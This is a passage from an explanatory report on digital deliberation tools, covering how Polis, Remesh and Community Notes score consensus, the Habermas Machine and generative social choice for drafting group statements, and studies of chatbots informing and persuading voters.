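On Remesh, the organisers usually name the groups in advance, for example Israelis and Palestinians. The software then scores each statement by its support in the group that supports it least. Revel and Pénigaud illustrate this with two statements. The table shows their example alongside Polis's score, assuming groups of equal size.

| Statement | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Lowest (Remesh) | Product (Polis) |
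|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 45% | 10% | 0.080 |
| B | 30% | 35% | 32.5% | 30% | 0.105 |

B wins on both bridging scores, although A has more supporters (90 to 65, if each party has 100 members). Preferring B makes sense when neither side can act without the other, as in peace talks, because the Republicans would reject A. But most people in both parties do not support B, and a report that listed it as common ground would hide this. Organisers can avoid the mistake by publishing each group's support and requiring a statement to have the support of, say, at least half of every group to count as common ground, which would rule out both A and B.

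Revel and Pénigaud also imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats. Members of each party all agree with each other, except that one Republican and one Democrat share a couple of opinions. Under Remesh's rule, a statement that only those two people support (1 percent of each party) beats one that every Democrat and no Republican supports. Polis happens to avoid this result because of the 1 and 2 in its formula. The two-person statement scores (2/102)², or about 0.0004, and the Democrats' statement scores (101/102) × (1/102), or about 0.0097.

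The two rules can also favour different statements in less artificial cases. Blair and colleagues consider a population split 70/30 between two groups, and statements with 60 percent support overall. Remesh's rule favours a statement that 60 percent of each group supports. Polis's rule gives that statement a score of 0.36, but gives 0.43 to a statement supported by everyone in the smaller group and 43 percent of the larger group.

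They object that both platforms divide people into groups only once, which can miss important disagreements. Instead, they treat every statement as a division between the people who approve of it and the people who don't. A statement scores well if it has support on both sides of many such divisions. They propose two versions of this measure and compare them with Polis's own measure, using votes by 339 people on 54 statements in a Polis conversation about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle.

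Each measure ranked a different statement first. The top statement under Polis's measure was a warning that customers would have to pay more and might go out less, which 59 percent approved. Under one of the new measures it was a statement calling the increase a good if imperfect start on income inequality (72 percent), and under the other it was one saying that no business should pay less than a livable wage (63 percent). An official who read only the top statement would see a worry about the policy under one formula and support for it under another, even though the votes were the same. As with the Borda count, picking the formula is partly a political decision, and here a software developer usually makes it.

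### Community Notes

On Community Notes, users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The ratings show which corrections people accept, which is a narrower question than what they want. The system is relevant because it is designed to find agreement across political divides without sorting people into groups.

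Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) set out its model in *Gaming Consensus*. In slightly different notation, the predicted rating that user *u* gives to note *n* is

rating = *m* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ·*f*ₙ

The term *m* is the general level of ratings across the platform, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is compared with others. The rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, is a position on a single scale that the software works out from past ratings, and *f*ₙ is the note's position on the same scale. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and note are on the same side of the scale and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's helpfulness, after adjusting for generosity and viewpoint, is *i*ₙ. The software chooses the values that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. A note generally needs an *i*ₙ above 0.40 to appear in public.

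Suppose *m* is 0.3, all raters are of average generosity (*i*ᵤ = 0), and half have a viewpoint of +1 and half −1. If the first half rate a note helpful and the second half do not, then, ignoring the penalty, 0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0. This gives *i*ₙ = 0.2 and *f*ₙ = 0.5, so the note counts as slanted and is not published. If both halves rate it helpful, *i*ₙ is 0.7 and the note is published.

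If only the first half rate the note and they all like it, the ratings show only that *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ is 0.7, so the note could be excellent or merely partisan. Equal penalties on the two terms would make each of them at most 0.35, which is below the threshold, and more praise from the same side would not change this.

The model therefore holds back notes until people with different views have rated them. Selvam and colleagues report that of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, 7.9 percent had helpful status and 88 percent needed more ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that published notes appeared after an average of 26 hours, by which time many people had already seen the post.

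Truong and colleagues ran the algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were really helpful. With about as many ratings per note as on X, it left more than 40 percent of the helpful notes unpublished under every condition they tried. When every simulated rater rated every note, it left 1.3 percent unpublished. The two tests also differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that missing ratings cause much of the loss. The estimates depend on assumptions about how people rate, and X's full system has further checks that could change the results.

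Dishonest raters are another problem. In the same simulations, the algorithm broke down when about 12 percent of raters consistently marked helpful notes as unhelpful. Selvam and colleagues found that coordinated raters could also fake agreement across viewpoints. Among notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, fewer than ten additional ratings could push up to 10.7 percent of them over the threshold. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, report that X has since added protections. A public consultation that decided how a city spent its money would give people similar reasons to cheat.

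### Predicting missing votes

Remesh fills in missing votes by predicting how each person would have voted. Its software combines language models, which process the wording of the statements, with hidden scores, similar to *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, for people and statements. It then uses the completed matrix to find statements with high support in every group. A language model condenses these statements, experts review the result, and the participants vote on it.

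Revel and Pénigaud report that the predictions are 75 to 80 percent accurate. How good that is depends on how predictable the votes are. If 70 percent of all votes are agreements, a program that always predicts agreement will be right 70 percent of the time without using any information about the person.

Errors in individual predictions can bias the totals. Suppose the software is right 80 percent of the time, whichever way a person would have voted. A statement with 10 percent real support in a group will appear to have 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 percent, because there are more opponents to misclassify than supporters. Strong opposition then looks milder than it is, which matters a great deal on a platform that ranks statements by their lowest support in any group.

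The winner can change if the predictions are less accurate for one group. If the software predicted every vote on statements A and B, with 80 percent accuracy for Democrats and 60 percent for Republicans, A's predicted support would be 68 percent among Democrats and 42 percent among Republicans, and B's would be 38 and 47 percent. A would then have the higher minimum (42 against 38) and win on bridging, although nine in ten Republicans do not support it. A real platform mixes predicted votes with actual ones, so the distortion would be smaller, but organisers should still publish the accuracy for each group separately. The final vote on Remesh should expose a bad statement that got through, but it cannot restore a good one that the predictions eliminated.

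Polis fills in missing votes only to draw the map, and it calculates consensus from real votes. But the map determines the groups, so missing votes still matter. Blair and colleagues tested their effect using surveys that asked French voters which presidential candidates they approved of. They hid some of the votes and checked whether each measure still ranked the candidates in the same order. With fewer than half of the votes visible, Polis's ranking became noticeably less accurate. When they also imitated how Polis chooses what to show people, its ranking tended towards the reverse of the correct one when few votes were visible. Their own measures stayed largely accurate. In a public collection of Polis conversations, the median conversation has 15.5 percent of its possible votes.

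The test was harsher than most real conversations. The elections had 16 and 12 candidates, so when 15 percent of a voter's votes were visible, that was only about two votes, compared with about eight in the Seattle conversation. But even with every vote visible, Polis's measure ranked François Bayrou, a centrist whom 47 percent of voters approved of in 2007, 11th out of 12. Blair and colleagues attribute this to how the software had grouped the voters.

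### Ride-hailing in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis came in 2015, when Taiwan was deciding how to regulate Uber. Civic-minded programmers had set up a process called vTaiwan, in which organisers explained an issue to the public, collected opinions online and then held face-to-face talks on a possible law. The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers to the Polis stage and recruited others through Facebook advertisements. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Small and colleagues analysed the 1,238 participants who cast at least seven votes and the 98 statements that moderators kept.

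The map showed one group in favour of Uber and one against it. The axis separating them accounted for 22 percent of the variation in the votes, and the second axis for only 6.2 percent. But both groups agreed that safety was the top priority, drivers should have liability insurance and regulation should be fair. Even taxi drivers mostly accepted that Uber's arrival was a chance to improve transport services.

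Wording mattered here, as it does in polls. Uber's opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but did not deny that taxi services could be better. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed such distinctions. Participants who dislike the wording of one statement can write another, which is a real advantage. But vague wording can also create agreement. Both groups wanted fair regulation but still disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, which was what the government had to settle.

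The exercise informed Taiwan's national policy on ride-hailing, according to Blair and colleagues. It is hard to say how much Polis contributed to the outcome, since officials and companies later negotiated in person. The insurance requirement is the clearest example of a proposal a legislator could have used directly, because it was specific and both groups supported it.

### Bowling Green, Kentucky

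A much larger consultation took place in Bowling Green and the surrounding Warren County, which has about 150,000 residents and is expected to have 233,000 by 2050. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, the organisers used Polis to ask residents what they wanted to see in their community over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people contributed 3,940 ideas and cast more than a million votes, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*.

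Jigsaw, a Google unit, then processed the results with Sensemaker, a tool that runs on Google's Gemini language model. Sensemaker grouped the ideas by theme, measured how much people agreed with each and drafted a report for planners and the public. Apolitical says this took minutes and would have taken a team days or weeks. The report covered 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Doug Gorman, the elected head of the county government, told Bowling Green Daily News that redeveloping the riverfront had over 80 percent positive votes.

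The 8,000 people cast about a million votes on 3,940 ideas, only about 3 percent of the 31.5 million votes possible if everyone had voted on every idea. The average idea had around 250 votes. If those voters had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 6 percentage points for all residents, and about 14 points for an opinion group that made up a fifth of them. So the data could show that the riverfront was popular, but they were much weaker evidence about which of two fairly popular ideas had more support across groups.

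Eight groups of volunteers, covering subjects such as housing and public health, reviewed the results of the votes alongside their own ideas and wrote recommendations. The BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which the county's governing body received in April 2026, recommends nine priority initiatives. These include developing the riverfront, creating a universal system of childcare and early education, and telling a coordinated story about the region to attract talent. The riverfront proposal can be traced back to the votes, but many of the others could have come from either the residents or the volunteers. The county would still have to approve and pay for the projects.

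### Who takes part

Gorman told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting on a local controversy draws 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. Getting 8,000 participants is a large improvement on that. But they chose to take part, like the people who answered the *Literary Digest* poll, and their votes don't show what the other 95 percent of the county thinks.

Participation is also uneven among those who join. In Taiwan, about one participant in twenty wrote a statement, so a minority set the agenda for everyone else. Small and colleagues add that people who arrive early don't see later statements unless they come back, and that early statements collect more votes.

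Bridging does not correct for any of this. It protects small groups that take part by counting their approval as much as a large group's, but it gives no weight to people who stay away. The obvious remedy is to recruit participants as a pollster would. PBS describes a national follow-up called We the People, for which the pollster Scott Rasmussen says he chose about 2,500 Americans at random and balanced the sample by age, race, party and education. Organisers could also run an open conversation first to collect ideas, then ask a random sample to vote on the best ones.

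### Voting without discussion

Revel and Pénigaud call Polis "minimally reflective". Participants read opinions that may be new to them, which poll respondents usually don't, but they can vote on each in a few seconds without giving or hearing a reason. Unless the organisers add a briefing, participants may guess what an unfamiliar statement means from its wording, as people did with the Monetary Control Act. The pass button helps those who realise they have no view.

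Supporters could answer that reading many short statements helps participants learn what other people care about. The developers of Polis also hoped that showing participants the map while they voted would help to break political deadlocks. In 2021, they acknowledged that no study had yet examined how the different displays affect what people do. Organisers could test this by showing the map to a random half of the participants and comparing their later votes with those of the other half. They could also survey everyone before and after, as in a deliberative poll. Without such evidence, it is safer to treat the votes as quick opinions on a better set of statements than a pollster would have written.

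That is still useful to a citizens' assembly or the organisers of a deliberative poll, who otherwise have to guess which options the public would want to consider. But they can't tell from a list of popular statements which ones can be combined. Large majorities of residents may support more parks, better roads and lower taxes, and only people who compare the costs will discover that they can't have all three.

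## Language models that draft group statements

Someone still has to turn a list of popular statements from Polis into a plan that the people who voted for them could accept. A *group statement* is a text meant to express what a group can jointly accept. Mediators and committee chairs usually write one by listening to everybody and redrafting until the objections stop, which takes too long with a large group.

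Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which uses language models to draft group statements. One of them, Chris Summerfield, would like it to give political leaders "a better sense of what people ... really think" (Taipei Times, 2024). He finds surveys too limited for this, and citizens' assemblies costly, hard to organise and restricted in size.

### From private opinions to a group statement

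In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member of a group of up to five people says how far they agree with a position on the question, then privately writes three to ten sentences explaining why. A language model reads everyone's text and drafts 16 candidate statements. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and a program counts the predicted rankings as ballots. The system repeats this to produce four statements, which the participants rank themselves.

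Each participant then critiques the top-ranked statement. The drafting model uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write revisions, which the participants also rank. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the top-ranked revision, and say again how far they agree with the original position. One question takes about 15 minutes.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, according to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong. The drafting model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the smaller one has 1.4 billion. The developers trained the drafting model in three rounds, using drafts that human raters scored above 5 out of 7 for quality. The smaller one is a reward model, like those used to train chatbots, but it predicts a particular person's preferences. It takes the question,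 that person's opinion and one candidate statement, and produces a score. If two statements' scores differ by *d*, the estimated probability that the person prefers the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)). A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, 1 gives 73 percent and 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit participants' actual rankings.

### Counting the predicted votes

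Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carl are discussing the voting age, and that the reward model gives three candidate statements these scores:

| Candidate statement | Ana | Ben | Carl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: lower the age to 16 for all elections | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Y: lower it for local elections first | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Z: keep it at 18 and teach more politics in school | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

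The program keeps only the order of each person's scores. Ana ranks the statements X, Y, Z; Ben ranks them Y, Z, X; and Carl ranks them Z, Y, X. Y wins because it beats each of the others by two votes to one. Ben and Carl prefer it to X, and Ana and Ben prefer it to Z. Counting only first choices would produce a three-way tie.

X would have won if the scores had been added up, because Ana likes it so much. An earlier version of the system combined scores directly, either by weighing everyone equally or by considering only the least satisfied person. In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues object that this assumes one person's 0.6 means the same as another's, and that it may reward people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid both problems, but they ignore real differences in how much people care.

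The Habermas Machine uses the *Schulze method* to pick the winning statement. A statement that beats every other head to head, as Y does, wins. The method also handles voting cycles. Suppose that in a group of seven, A beats B by 5 votes to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The method compares chains of victories, and the strength of a chain is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 5, and C's direct victory over A has a strength of 4, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, because A's direct victory over B has a strength of 5, while B can reach A only through C, with a strength of 4. A therefore wins, although a majority prefers C to A.

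The developers chose the Schulze method partly because a language model that writes 16 drafts will often produce several that are nearly the same. If only first choices counted, two near-copies of a popular draft would split its supporters, and both could lose to a less popular draft. Under this method, adding a near-copy does not hurt the original. According to the explainer, the developers also wanted a rule that is hard to manipulate by ranking dishonestly.

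### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, a human mediator also wrote group statements, and participants preferred the machine's in 56 percent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*. They rated the machine's statements as more informative, clearer and less biased. Huxley's *Habermas's Machine*, a magazine article, reports that 439 people took part in this comparison. If each had made a single independent choice, the margin of error would be nearly 5 percentage points, so the machine's lead is probably real but not large.

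The mediators were untrained people from the same pool as the participants, so the result does not show that the system writes better statements than a professional mediator would. Its speed may matter more, because it wrote a statement in seconds and the mediators took several minutes, a big difference for anyone who wants to serve thousands of groups.

The groups were also less divided after the process. Human mediators reduced disagreement by about as much, while disagreement did not fall in a comparison group whose members saw opinions without any mediation. So drafting and criticising a common text seems to reduce disagreement more than just reading other people's opinions. We can't tell from these comparisons how the machine would do against a moderated conversation like those in a deliberative poll.

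The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports that Tessler, asked about Brexit by an audience, said the shifts in opinion were small and views on deeply entrenched issues hardly moved. The choice of questions may also have made agreement easier. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) notes that a language model generated the questions from a few examples, and that the developers then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. A government can't leave out a dispute for that reason. Some hard questions did remain, such as whether to privatise the National Health Service.

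People might also move towards a group statement because they want to fit in. Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and the developers found no statistical link between the bias in a statement and how opinions changed afterwards. These findings are reassuring, but people do not always notice pressure, and a small effect could be hard to detect when opinions changed so little.

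The researchers repeated the test with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, recruited with help from the Sortition Foundation, which promotes the use of lotteries in politics. The representative sample matters because the 2,110 people whose answers trained the system were a convenience sample with too few over-65s. The main results held, and on certain topics different groups moved in the same direction. The researchers called the event a virtual citizens' assembly, but it resembled one mainly in its sampling. They deliberately chose not to address the quality of participants' information, so participants didn't receive the evidence and expert testimony that members of an assembly do.

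### Majority and minority views

A group statement can please four people out of five by ignoring the fifth. To check for this, the researchers used text embeddings, which turn each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. They found the direction in which the numbers change between "voting should be compulsory" and "voting should not be compulsory", then measured where each opinion and each group statement fell along it.

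If four people are at +1 and one is at −1, a statement that weighs everyone equally should be at (4 × 1 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The first group statements gave majorities and minorities weight roughly in proportion to their size. The statements revised after the critiques gave minorities more weight than that, which would put the statement in this example below 0.6. One likely reason is that people who dislike a draft have the most to write about it.

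Participants preferred the revised statements, so giving extra weight to dissenters did not reduce support for them much. Whether the extra weight is fair depends on how the statement will be used. A neighbourhood association that needs everyone's cooperation may want to concede more to its dissenters, but an official who reads the statement as a measure of opinion will overestimate how evenly the group was divided. Publishing the number of people on each side next to the text would prevent this.

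The embeddings are also a crude measure because they reduce a paragraph to one position between yes and no, while a good compromise may introduce an idea that lies on neither side. People asked to judge the statements rated the machine's higher than the human mediators' for presenting the majority position, but not significantly differently for including the minority position.

### A slate of statements

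Some people want incompatible things, and a single statement can hide this. Fish and colleagues designed *generative social choice* (2023) to produce a slate of several statements instead, as Revel and Pénigaud explain. If *n* people share a slate of *k* statements, every like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people should be represented. With 100 people and 5 statements, that means groups of 20 or more.

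Suppose 100 residents write down what they want to do with a disused airfield. Sixty want housing, 25 want a park and 15 want a solar farm. If the organisers chose the five most popular statements, all five might be about housing, since each could have 60 supporters. In each round of generative social choice, a language model tries to write a statement that makes the 20th most satisfied person as satisfied as possible. A language model with a different prompt predicts how each resident would rate it. The 20 who would like it most count as represented, and the next round considers only the others.

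Statements about housing will win three of the five rounds and represent all 60 housing supporters. A statement about the park will represent 20 of the 25 people who want a park. A statement that supports only solar power does badly in the early rounds, because only 15 people want a solar farm and the 20th most satisfied resident would prefer something else. The last 20 residents are the 15 who want solar power and the remaining 5 who want a park, so the final statement has to suit both groups, perhaps by proposing solar panels surrounded by a path and trees.

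The guarantee behind this is called *justified representation*. In its basic form, with *n* people and *k* statements on the slate, if at least *n*/*k* people all approve of the same statement, at least one of them must approve of something on the slate. This is a weak guarantee, because the other 19 people in a group of 20 could still approve of nothing on it. Fish and colleagues strengthened it by assigning each person to one statement on the slate. With 100 people and five statements, no group of 20 can all rate the same missing statement 5 or higher while all rating their assigned statements below 5.

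If 20 such people existed, all of them would still have been present at the start of the round in which the first of them dropped out. The missing statement would therefore have been available, and all 20 would have rated it at least 5. The procedure chooses the statement with the highest 20th rating, so everyone who dropped out in that round must have rated the chosen statement at least 5. That includes the person who supposedly rated it below 5, which is a contradiction, so no such group can exist.

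The proof assumes that the language model finds the best possible statement and that the predicted ratings are correct. The first assumption was a problem in practice because the model did not respond well enough to the size of the group it was supposed to satisfy. Fish and colleagues therefore had it write drafts from clusters of similar opinions and from random selections of opinions. Revel and Pénigaud report that this is the only method they reviewed with a provable guarantee of representation. But the guarantee applies to the opinions the model predicts, so the organisers have to ask people to find out whether it holds for their actual opinions.

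### Whether the simulated election is needed

Both systems predict what people would think of texts they have not seen. A simpler option is to give a chatbot all the opinions and ask it to write a group statement.

The developers of the Habermas Machine tested their system with parts removed and concluded that the simulated election, meaning the predicted rankings and the rule for counting them, contributed most to producing statements that participants endorsed. Fish and colleagues found that people rated statements a model had written from a direct prompt about as highly as those from their full method.

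The results are compatible if the drafting models differed in quality, because a better model may write good drafts so reliably that choosing among them adds little. The gain from choosing the best of 16 drafts depends on how much they vary. If the share of people who would approve of each draft follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best of 16 will on average beat a typical draft by about 1.77 × 5, or 9 points. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, the gain is less than 2 points, and imperfect predictions of people's rankings would reduce it further.

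The two studies also had different aims. A directly prompted slate could be just as popular on average and still leave 20 out of 100 people without a statement that reflects their views. Average ratings would not reveal this, so Fish and colleagues' finding does not show that their guarantee is useless.

The developers of the Habermas Machine tried a newer model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, without special training. It was significantly worse at predicting people's rankings than the much smaller reward model, which is evidence that training on real rankings helps with prediction. Organisers would also want to know whether people prefer the full system's statement to one that a current chatbot wrote in a single attempt, which this comparison doesn't show. They could easily test this by having both systems write a statement from the same opinions and asking people to vote.

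There would be a reason to keep the election even if the chatbot did better. Tessler and colleagues value the election partly because organisers can see the counting rule and change it, for example to give minorities more weight. When a chatbot writes the statement from a single prompt, nobody can tell how much weight each opinion had.

### Participants who never meet

Users of the Habermas Machine write to the system and read what it produces. Mediators call this arrangement caucusing, in which the mediator goes back and forth between parties who do not meet. Palomo Hernández argues that it confines participation to private, individual acts and reduces people to generating and rating opinions. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly holds that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation.

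The developers concede much of this criticism. At the 2025 event, the legal philosopher José Luis Martí asked whether the system helps people reach agreement through argument or merely refines agreement that already exists. Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" and acknowledged that it loses emotional cues and the bonds people form in person. He hoped to see AI combined with traditional discussion.

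Keeping people apart also has some advantages, because a participant with an unpopular view doesn't have to defend it to a confident stranger or put their name to it. Participants often reported learning about the issue and about other people's views, and most of the time they felt they had influenced the result.

By deliberative democrats' standard, though, the process lacks a direct exchange of reasons between participants, which is an important part of deliberation. Carl may learn from the group statement that some people want 16-year-olds to vote because they pay tax, but he can't ask Ana why that should matter when children who buy sweets also pay tax, and she doesn't have to answer him. The closest thing to a reply is the critique stage, where participants send their comments to the language model rather than to each other.

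How much this matters depends on what the group will do next. If it needs only a text, such as a party platform or a list of questions for an assembly, written exchanges may be enough. If the same people must carry out the agreement, they may also need to trust each other. Tessler and colleagues accept that a policy everyone supports in principle can fail for lack of this trust.

### Agreement and vagueness

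Selecting statements based on their approval can favour vague ones, like the call for fair regulation that both sides endorsed in Taiwan. Palomo Hernández objects more generally that the design overrates agreement and that deliberation has other goals.

Participants in groups of five found the machine's statements more informative than those of the human mediators. In the session on compulsory voting that the explainer reproduces, the winning statement took a position, mainly against compulsion. But a high rating for informativeness does not show that a statement would settle a decision. Organisers could test that by giving the text to officials who had not seen the discussion and asking which of several policies it rules out. The statement is too vague to use if two officials cite it in support of opposite policies.

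People can also endorse a statement without wanting what it describes. Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which they need not believe deeply. A person might rank a statement first because it describes the group fairly or because the alternatives are worse. An official who has a group statement therefore still needs to ask people about the policy itself to learn what the public prefers.

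Statements could become even vaguer in larger groups. For a group of 1,000, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A hundred tables of ten people would each produce a statement, each cluster of ten tables would combine its statements, and the ten clusters would then agree on a final text. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage, which is much easier than checking a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

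The stages could also filter out minorities. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people share an unpopular view and the organisers assign seats at random. An average table will have one such person, and almost no table will have a majority of them. If most tables' statements give the view half a sentence, it may disappear when the clusters combine them. A slate of ten statements would reserve one for any like-minded group of 100. The extra weight that critiques give to dissenters might offset the loss, but Tessler and colleagues say the staged approach still needs testing.

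### Accuracy of the summaries

Before the 2020s, most programs for summarising text picked out the sentences that seemed statistically important and joined them together. The result was usually clumsy, but every sentence came from the original text. A language model writes new sentences, so its summary reads better but may contain claims that nobody made.

The session on compulsory voting shows how hard such additions can be to classify. The group statement proposed that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without coercion, which no participant had mentioned. A human mediator who suggested this would deserve some credit, and the participants could read it, criticise it and rank it below the other drafts. But a minister who read the same sentence in a report on 1,000 opinions would probably assume that many citizens had asked for it. Organisers should mark ideas that came from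 the machine, even when participants later adopted them.

Reviewers can detect invented claims by checking a random sample of the report's claims against what participants wrote. If 5 percent of the claims in a long report are invented, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. To detect omissions, reviewers can draw a random sample of participants' opinions and look for each one in the report. Approval votes can't replace either check, because each participant knows only what they wrote themselves.

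AI can help reviewers check summaries. Tessler and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found more flaws in summaries when a language model supplied criticisms. These criticisms help reviewers decide where to look, but reviewers would still need to check some passages that the model did not criticise, since it may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the summary.

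### Predicted rankings and dishonest opinions

The predicted votes decide which statements participants get to vote on. Revel and Pénigaud describe this step as uninterpretable. In the voting age example, suppose the reward model wrongly predicts that Ben prefers Z to Y. Ben and Carl then outvote Ana in the predicted vote, and Z wins instead of Y. Participants might later reject Z, but they can choose Y only if it was among the four statements they saw.

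Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. The system could also ask a participant a question whenever its prediction of their view is uncertain. Both remedies are sensible for a group of five people with three drafts. With 16 drafts, checking the predictions carefully is about as much work as ranking the drafts unaided, and the people whose views the model most often gets wrong may be those who find the task hardest. Organisers could instead check the predictions for each social group against the participants' real rankings of the four finalists.

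The Schulze method offers some protection against dishonest rankings, but not against dishonest opinions. A participant who would accept starting with local elections might write that only a vote in every election is acceptable, to pull the drafts in that direction. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes sincerity, that people may learn to manipulate it with practice, and that it is unknown whether participants would deliberate in good faith with real political stakes. Participants in the experiments had little to gain from lying, since no law depended on the result.

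Trust would also depend on who runs the system. Palomo Hernández points out that Google benefits if AI looks socially useful and demands for regulation weaken. That does not make the findings false, but most of the evidence, including the 2026 assessment, comes from the people who built the system. A government that planned to use it would benefit from paying for a test by researchers with no connection to the company.

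### AI Reflectors

Revel and Pénigaud propose a different use of language models, which they call *AI Reflectors*. These would report where people agree, where their differences can't be reconciled, and the reasons and emotions behind each view.

An AI Reflector would work in at least two steps. First, each person would answer an open question in their own words, and a language model would prompt them to think further by offering arguments, other people's experiences or contrary facts. Second, a model would summarise all the revised answers. Unlike the Habermas Machine, the Reflector would not necessarily predict how each person would rate a set of drafts. Revel and Pénigaud want to find out whether a good enough summary makes those predictions unnecessary.

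A report of this kind on the airfield might show that nearly everyone wants the site open to the public, that supporters of housing worry about their children's rents, and that some supporters of the park would reject any building at all. A planner could do more with this than with a statement that the community favours a balanced development. The Habermas Machine could produce something similar if its developers changed its instructions. Tessler and colleagues already count "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as a form of common ground.

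Revel and Pénigaud class the tool as not interpretable and the Habermas Machine as somewhat interpretable. They acknowledge that the tool depends on the unproven assumption that language models can summarise such opinions faithfully. They also fear that a model that helps people reflect could interfere with their thinking, or that people could come to rely on it too much.

Dropping the election would remove the only part of the process that gives each person a definite weight. If the report described residents who oppose all building as a small fringe, they would have no vote count to disprove it. Organisers could fix this by having participants vote on the finished report, including its account of the disagreements. The residents who oppose all building are best placed to judge the paragraph explaining why, and if most of them do not recognise their reasons in it, the model should rewrite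 it.

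## AI that informs, interviews and moderates

A program that drafts group statements can only work with what participants have written, so if they knew little about the subject or didn't explain their views, the statement will have the same gaps. Language models can also help earlier, while people still do the deliberating. A chatbot can answer a participant's questions, ask for the reasons behind her answers, or moderate her discussion with other people. Human staff do this work in deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, which stay small partly because it is hard to find enough staff.

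### Answering questions

About a third of chatbot users in Britain, or up to 13 percent of eligible voters, used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs before the general election of July 2024. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues found this by surveying 2,499 eligible voters just after the election (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025).

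They also ran a randomised trial to see what people learn this way. They asked 1,147 UK residents to rate how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person then researched two of the four subjects, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two subjects served as a comparison. Research made people more likely to believe the true statements and less likely to believe the false ones, and the chatbots did this about as well as the search engines. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search engine users.

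The data don't quite show that chatbots inform people as well as search engines do. In the study's statistical model, the gap between belief in true and false statements started at 0.67, and research with a search engine widened it by 0.26. Using a chatbot instead added only 0.02, with a plausible range of −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from a third less effective than search to one and a half times as effective. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey got a similar result from two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people who used Google.

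Neither team compared a chatbot with what participants in a deliberation usually get, a written briefing and a panel of experts. Unlike a briefing, a chatbot can respond to a question nobody anticipated, or explain a term without making the reader feel foolish. People who tried a voting-advice chatbot in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) appreciated not needing to know the terminology beforehand, and most thought they had learned something. But the odds of reporting a larger gain were 2.4 times as high for people who used chatbots daily as for people who rarely or never did. Frequent users may be easier to please, so it helps to test knowledge as well as confidence before and after the conversation, as *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) did in the United States and India.

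Chatbots are also harder to check than briefing documents. An advisory committee can approve a briefing document before participants read it, but a chatbot writes a new answer to every question. If 500 participants ask ten questions each, the chatbot will write 5,000 answers that the committee hasn't seen. The committee could instead approve the chatbot's instructions and source documents, then read a random sample of the conversations. This would catch a chatbot that regularly slants its answers, though probably not one that misleads a few people badly.

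### Persuasion

Learning about a subject can change people's opinions even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who researched a subject moved towards progressive views on it, by about the same amount whether they used a search engine or a chatbot. A chatbot instructed to persuade can have a far larger effect.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading language models with several kinds of human persuader. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader (typically 14 minutes), and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved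 opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
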